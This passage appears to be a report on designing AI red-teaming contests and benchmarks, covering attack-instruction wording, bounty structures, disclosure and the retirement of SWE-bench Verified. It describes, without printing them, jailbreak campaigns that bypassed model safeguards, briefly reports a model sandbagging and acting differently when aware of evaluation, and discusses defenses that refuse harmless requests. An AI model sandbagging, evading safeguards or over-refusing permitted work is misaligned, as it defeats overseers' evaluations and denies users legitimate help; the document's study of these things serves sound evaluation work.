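- **Framing.** Some instructions simply asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a particular risk. People often received limits on what they could do, but AI attackers were commonly told to ignore ethical limits.

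To measure the effects of wording, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, including the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same attacking model then produced 100 attacks from each version and tried each attack on five target models. Technical failures left 20,812 of the 22,500 results usable.

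| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The evidence is strongest for the level of detail, which the researchers controlled directly. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and loss of autonomy, but for psychological harm the most detailed version had the highest success rate. The evidence for examples and definitions is much weaker. Only two of the five original texts contained examples and only two contained definitions, so something else about those texts could explain the differences.

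Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31). Organizers should therefore publish their instructions with the results and shouldn't treat a harm as absent if they never asked anyone to look for it. The simulations did not vary pay or time limits and involved no human attackers, so organizers can't use them to decide how much to pay or how long a contest should last.

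### What to pay for

| Payment for | What it encourages | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The first break | Speed | Little reason to investigate the cause |
| The number of breaks | Trying a method on many targets | Paying repeatedly for one weakness |
| The shortest attack | Removing unnecessary words | Length says little about harm |
| Severity | Looking for serious failures | Judges may disagree about what is serious |
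| Novelty | Exploring neglected areas | Entrants can't tell what the developer already knows |
| A documented flaw | Testing whether a failure is systematic | Slow, expert review |

Three large contests tried very different combinations of these.

The 2023 Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, made it easy to take part. Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and competed for a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organizers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations with eight models.

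The participants made 2,702 submissions. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* reports that getting the chatbots to break their own rules was rather hard, but getting them to state falsehoods was easy. The event gave a broad picture of what ordinary users might encounter, but it was a poor comparison of companies because the data did not identify the vendors, and some had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete systems with extra filters.

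In 2024 the DEF CON organizers asked for evidence of flaws in a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw was any behavior that did not match OLMo's *model card*, a public description of the model's abilities and limits. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

At first, many people submitted single prompts that had made the model misbehave. Those proved little, because everyone expects a language model to fail occasionally. On the first day, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single cases and $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then mass-produced single cases that got around the model's safeguards, so the judges stopped paying $50 for that type at the end of the day.

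When a documented flaw earns $500 and a single case earns $50, documenting a flaw makes financial sense only if it takes less than ten times as long as finding another single case. But the $50 payments did keep people involved. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, then benefited when they began paying $50 for them. He was frustrated again when the judges stopped these payments for his type of attack, but he stayed and earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments and the later, stricter standard. They recommend rewarding some single cases but limiting how many.

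The winner of the prize for best single submission describes a similar change of approach in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. The winner earned a first bounty for getting around the safeguards. After the rules changed, they studied the model card instead and found that the model gave legal advice and invented legal documents. The judges asked for 20 different prompts instead of the original eight, and the developers then added a warning about professional advice to the model card. The account is good evidence of how the rule changed one person's work, though the winner also had help from the organizers.

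OpenAI's 2025 challenge on Kaggle put even more weight on the quality of reports. It offered $500,000 for previously unknown problems in the open model gpt-oss-20b. The event listing *Red‑Teaming Challenge* limits each team to five distinct issues, each with a reproducible report. Judges scored severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming*.

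More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, and the final ranking had over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). One honorable mention went to work on *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability. ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, says the entry documented that the model behaved inconsistently when it was aware of being evaluated. A contest that counted only successful attacks might have given this finding no points, because it concerns a pattern across many answers.

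Requiring reports creates a lot of work for judges, particularly now that AI can write plausible ones in seconds. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites a January 2026 news story that curl, a popular program for transferring data, had ended its payments for security reports to stop people from flooding it with AI-written junk. A cap like Kaggle's limits the number of reports, and judges can quickly reject many of those they receive by rerunning the evidence. At DEF CON in 2024, the organizers recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't exaggerate a failure rate by leaving out the model's good answers.

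A prize for the shortest attack needs much less judging. In the contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the entrant with the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Each success also scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the attack. Rewarding short attacks encourages entrants to find which words matter, and that could help developers understand a weakness. But cutting an attack from 200 tokens to 100 raises the score only from 4,800 to 4,900, so most of the incentive to shorten it comes from the $200 prize.

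Most contests should probably offer a small, capped payment for single failures and a much larger one for documented flaws. Organizers who mainly want to compare models should instead count at most one break per entrant on each target, as Gray Swan did.

### When it pays to hold back a method

An entrant who finds a method that works on many targets has to decide when to use it. A single method can be valuable. In the later Gray Swan contest, for example, one person submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. There is no evidence that this person delayed using the method.

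Waiting makes sense if using the method early makes it less valuable later, for example because the developer fixes the weakness between waves. Suppose a method would earn $1,000 in the first wave and $3,000 in the second, which has more targets. If the entrant uses it in the first wave, there is a 60% chance that it won't work in the second. If the entrant waits, there is a 20% chance that someone else will report it first and make it worthless.

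| Choice | Expected earnings |
|---|---|
| Use it in both waves if possible | $1,000 + 0.4 × $3,000 = $2,200 |
| Save it for the second wave | 0.8 × $3,000 = $2,400 |
| Use it early and receive a $500 bonus | $2,200 + $500 = $2,700 |

Without a bonus, the entrant gains $200 on average by waiting. Any early-reporting bonus above $200 removes that advantage. In general, if *A* and *B* are the earnings in the two waves, *q* is the chance that early use ruins the method and *r* is the chance that waiting does, the bonus has to exceed

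(*q* − *r*) × *B* − *A*

If the developer leaves the model unchanged until the contest ends and rivals can't see the attack, *q* falls to about zero and the entrant has no reason to wait. The 2025 challenge kept breaks private and paid extra for being first, so entrants had little to gain by waiting. Gray Swan's weekly contest, *Proving Ground*, offers speed bonuses within each wave and rewards weekly participation. But the $200 prize for the shortest attack encouraged waiting, since an entry submitted just before the deadline gives rivals no time to shorten theirs.

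Leaving a serious weakness in a public product until the contest ends could put its users at risk. The developer can instead fix the product immediately while the contest continues on an unchanged copy. The organizers should pay the early bonus only for a description of the general method. Otherwise, an entrant could collect it for one narrow example and save the rest for later.

### Releasing the results in stages

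Publishing successful attacks lets other researchers check the results and build better defenses, but criminals can use them too. McGregor and colleagues consider it an open question what to disclose and when. The usual compromise is *staged disclosure*, in which developers get the details first and the public gets them later or only in part.

After DEF CON 2023, the organizers planned to withhold the results until February 2024, about six months, so that companies could fix the problems, according to Radanliev (2023), in *Red Teaming Generative AI/NLP, the BB84 quantum cryptography protocol*. Dziemian and colleagues divided their data by recipient instead:

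| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | All the attack data |
| Each participating AI company | Attacks on its own models and on open models |
| The public | The testing software and 95 attacks on the open model Qwen |

None of the 95 public attacks worked on the closed models. That protects those companies' customers, but people who run Qwen are still exposed. Delays also do less for open models, because a developer who releases a safer version can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

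Organizers should set the publication date before the contest, or a developer may keep asking for more time. They should also decide in advance whether sponsors can keep their models' names out of the results. After the 2025 challenge, seven of the 22 models remained anonymous at the request of AI companies. Their success rates are public, but customers can't use them to choose between products. Organizers can usually publish the rules, totals and model names without giving attackers useful details.

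### Defenses that refuse everything

An agent that refuses every request will resist every attack but be useless. Such an agent would have come first in Gray Swan's 2025 ranking, which was based on the number of successful attacks divided by the number of chats. The contest also set aside $10,000 to pay people who found harmless requests that the agents refused, but those findings did not affect the ranking.

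*The Attacker Moves Second* counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's original task. This rule makes the attacker's job harder, but a defense that refuses everything still gets a perfect score, so organizers also need to test how well the agent does ordinary tasks.

Contests in which agents both attack and defend have this kind of usefulness test. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) describes exercises in which an agent has to repair its own services and keep them available while attacking its opponents'. The Cyber Grand Challenge similarly multiplied security scores by availability scores.

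For AI agents, multiplication may give too little weight to security. Suppose three defenses each face 1,000 attacks and 100 ordinary tasks:

| Defense | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Share of attacks resisted × share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 20 | 70 | 0.69 |
| Permissive | 50 | 92 | 0.87 |

The permissive defense wins although it lets through two and a half times as many attacks as the cautious one. For an agent that can make payments, that may be the wrong result. The organizers could instead require a minimum level of usefulness and rank the defenses that reach it by how few attacks succeed. The cautious defense would win with a minimum of 65 tasks, and the permissive one with a minimum of 90. Defenders would have no reason to exceed the minimum, so the organizers should base it on what users need.

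The ordinary tasks should also resemble the attacks. If every attack arrives in an email and no ordinary task involves email, a defense could pass by ignoring all email. The harmless requests that entrants report as over-refusals would make good test cases for the next contest.

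## Changing the rules and retiring a benchmark

When organizers repeat a contest, they face entrants who have studied the previous round. The organizers can close the loopholes entrants used, but each new rule may open others, and each change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

### Eurisko's two fleets

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller with a fleet he had designed using his program Eurisko. The rules ran to more than 100 pages and gave each player a trillion imaginary credits to spend on up to 100 ships. Fleet design decided most battles, and tactics mattered little.

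The program in Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) started from a fleet of 20 large ships, varied the design, simulated battles between the versions and turned the results into new design rules. Each morning Lenat threw out rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gives himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missile weapons. Typical opponents had about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle, the opponent sank about 50 of Eurisko's ships and lost all of its own.

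Some of the fleet's strength came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so ships that needed 99 people carried 101, and the first hit left them with 100. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary ships couldn't hit. If Eurisko was losing, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start over. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

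The game's designers had tried to work out the best fleet beforehand with a mathematical model, and they were convinced it would consist of about 20 giant ships.

### The repairs for 1982

A draft of proposed changes survives in an archive of Stanford's computer files, in a directory labeled with Lenat's initials. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, goes through the weaknesses one by one. These are some of them:

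| Weakness in 1981 | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out | Ten missiles per launcher in a turret, with storage space needed for more |
| Some ships were impossible to hit | Certain lucky dice rolls give the attacker another chance |
| Players bought single weapons just to absorb damage | A hit destroys most such weapons outright |
| Crews repaired damaged ships unrealistically fast | No repairs in tournaments |
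| Ships arrived with fuel tanks they could drop | The fleet must include tugs for the tanks |

It isn't clear how much of this draft became official. Lenat confirms the ban on repairs and, in a companion paper, describes two other changes. His 1981 fleet used warships to meet a requirement for fuel ships in the rear, then swapped them instantly with damaged ships at the front. The rules allowed this, but other players had done it only in desperation, near the end of a deadlocked battle. The directors made swapping slower and outlawed fighters that flew into battle by themselves and then threw away the extra equipment.

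Lenat won again in 1982 with nearly the opposite fleet, in which most ships were very fast and had no armor. He writes that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

The account of what happened next comes from Lenat's memory. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), he says the organizers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 event. He also says they later asked him not to compete again and threatened to discontinue the tournament if he won in 1983. Johnson quotes no organizer. In his own paper, Lenat says only that the directors were chagrined by the first win, and he looks forward to competing in 1983. The details of the second fleet are also uncertain. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a players' forum thread, Pete reports finding a full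 listing of the 1981 fleet but none for 1982.

Housman reports that players had tried all the proposed changes in consolation rounds, with an "excellent reception." But those players may have been testing whether the game was fun, while Eurisko searched for whatever the rules allowed. Organizers should have someone search the draft rules for loopholes as Eurisko did, and AI agents can now do this. They could also pay entrants to report loopholes, so that entrants have less reason to save them for the contest.

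Late notice probably helped Lenat. He told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year, but by 1982 Eurisko had learned general principles that still applied. One was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. A newcomer would have had to start from scratch with only a week to prepare.

### Small steps and long notice

CASC, a yearly competition for programs that prove theorems automatically, takes a slower approach. It began in 1996, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019). The organizers aim to "carefully and gently influence research" by making small changes to the contest, which they expect to produce small changes in the programs, according to CASC's *Competition Organization*. They put the design online about five months in advance. Three respected researchers oversee the competition, and in 2026 none of them was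 competing, according to CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition*.

CASC can also try a new rule in one division without changing the others. In most divisions, a program gets one problem at a time, each with its own time limit. *GRUNGE* (2019) describes a division where programs get problems in batches, with one time limit for the whole batch, along with solved training problems. A program can learn from its earlier proofs and try a problem more than once. Developers who don't want to build a learning program can stay in the other divisions, whose results remain comparable with earlier years.

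Gradual change doesn't stop entrants from fitting their programs to the contest. The survey lists knowing how to optimize for the competition among the reasons the top provers succeed, and small rule changes let experienced teams keep using much of that knowledge. CASC's organizers acknowledge that negative effects are possible. A contest that changes little each year can also leave a bad rule in place for a long time.

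Five months is enough for a team that already has a program. QMUL Game AI (2022), a summary of advice from organizers of game contests, recommends announcing the next edition a year ahead so that teachers can build courses around it. A sensible approach is to immediately fix any scorer that awards undeserved points and regrade everyone, but to leave changes in what the contest rewards until the next round. The AI Cyber Challenge made its big changes between the semifinal and the final, and the SAT Competition took years to move from voluntary to compulsory proofs.

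### RoboCup's long-term goal

RoboCup, a yearly robot soccer competition, aims for autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050 under the official rules of soccer. Its organizers therefore change the rules gradually, removing the features that make the robots' game easier than human soccer.

In 2016, for example, the league in which every team uses the same model of robot replaced its orange ball with a black-and-white one. Until then, a robot could find the ball by looking for orange pixels. The new ball was harder to pick out because the field lines, the goals and much of each robot were also white. Teams wrote programs that looked for a round outline with dark patches, and many later trained small neural networks to recognize the ball. Neural networks were improving quickly in those years anyway, so the rule may only have sped up their adoption. But searching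 for orange no longer worked, and teams could see from the change which way later rules would go.

Teams that know a contest's final goal can invest in abilities they will need for several years. The game organizers similarly advise that a contest have a final goal and a plan for raising the difficulty. Without these, a contest may be over quickly, and the organizers note that entrants solved many earlier contests within a year or two.

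### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks usually have no next round in which to change the rules. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a reported problem in a public Python project, and the fix counts if the project's tests pass. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, three of them checking each task, and kept 500. AI companies soon began to report their scores routinely in announcements.

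OpenAI withdrew its support on February 23, 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

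- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** They rejected correct repairs over details that the task didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** They checked for extra features that nobody had asked for.
- **Other problems (5.1%).**

That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, so the leaders had little room left for honest improvement.

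The second reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task didn't state and linked it to a later version of the software. When OpenAI had another model probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced details of the original fix or the task text for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen material from those tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that added to their scores.

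The two problems make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't give, a model that has memorized the name has an advantage over one that can diagnose the bug but hasn't memorized the name.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and others adopted it too. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the switch for an independent dashboard that runs every model with the same setup. OpenAI retracted its recommendation five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. AI-assisted reviewers counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. As before, some tests were too strict, but others were so weak that incomplete repairs passed.

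The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the first count and 482 by the second. So at least 56 of its passes, and perhaps more than 100, were on broken tasks. OpenAI should have audited the replacement before recommending it.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, draws a general rule from this episode: no leaderboard without an audit trail. Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish:

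- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed
- which unstated requirements the tests contain
- what the organizers did to prevent and detect leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

The same would apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, others can't calculate the second score.

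This is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether buyers or developers would act on an audit trail. An audit trail would still help benchmark maintainers, because they could correct the scores instead of abandoning them.

### Signs that a rule has stopped working

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise but outside measures don't | The outside measure tests a different ability | Run the same systems on new, private tasks of the same kind |
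| Winners converge on one trick | It is simply the best method | Ask whether it would work outside the contest |
| The do-nothing baseline climbs | The new tasks include more cases where doing nothing is right | See which tasks it passes |
| Scores stall below the maximum | The remaining tasks are very hard | Have experts review the tasks that the best systems fail |

Ganhotra illustrates the first sign with older coding benchmarks. A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the tasks most and least similar to their training data. But the familiar tasks may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

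Traveller showed the second sign in its first year, when the runner-up's fleet was much like Eurisko's. The unhittable ship came close to the third, since a ship with no weapons could put off defeat indefinitely. Housman mentions games that ran for more than 400 turns without a result.

On a benchmark with fixed tasks, the do-nothing baseline shouldn't change, so any rise means somebody has altered the tasks or the scorer. In a contest between entrants, it can also rise because the opponents have become weaker. Organizers should therefore recalculate it every season.

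### Repairing scores without losing the history

A *versioned score* is reported with the exact tasks, scorer and harness used to produce it. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and reports results for only 484 of the 500 tasks. It also warns that Epoch significantly upgraded its test setup in February 2026. Readers who ignored that date might mistake the effect of a better setup for progress in the models.

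The number of old scores organizers can keep comparable with new ones depends on what they change. If they drop faulty tasks, they can recalculate old scores from the task-by-task results. If they correct the tests, they can run the corrected tests on stored answers. But if they rewrite the tasks or change an agent's tools or time limit, they have to run the old systems again, and some may no longer be available.

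Suppose organizers remove 82 flawed tasks from a benchmark of 500. In this invented example, the correction reverses the ranking:

| | Original score | Flawed tasks passed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 of 500 (80.0%) | 20 | 380 of 418 (90.9%) |
| Model B | 395 of 500 (79.0%) | 2 | 393 of 418 (94.0%) |

Model A gains 10.9 points and model B gains 15.0, so no single conversion factor could have turned old scores into new ones. Organizers who can't regrade every old run should at least test several systems under both versions and publish both scores for each.

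The choice of tasks to audit can also bias the correction. OpenAI looked for flaws in SWE-bench Verified among tasks that o3 often failed. Removing only the flawed tasks found this way would raise scores but keep tasks whose tests accept incorrect fixes. An audit should also include a random sample of the tasks that models pass.

Regrading is fair for a table used to compare systems, but prizes should follow the rules in force at the time. A contributor to the Traveller thread argues that organizers will seem biased if they reject a design as unrealistic without having required realism in advance. Another thinks Lenat's first fleet should never have qualified, because its use of drop tanks violated the principle of the rules, if not the letter. The first view is the better guide for organizers, since entrants can't design for an unwritten principle.

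Faulty tests are usually worth repairing. Leaked answers are a better reason to retire a benchmark, because developers can't easily remove them from models they have already trained. Organizers can then freeze the old ranking, label it clearly, and run the old benchmark alongside its replacement for a few months while someone audits the replacement.
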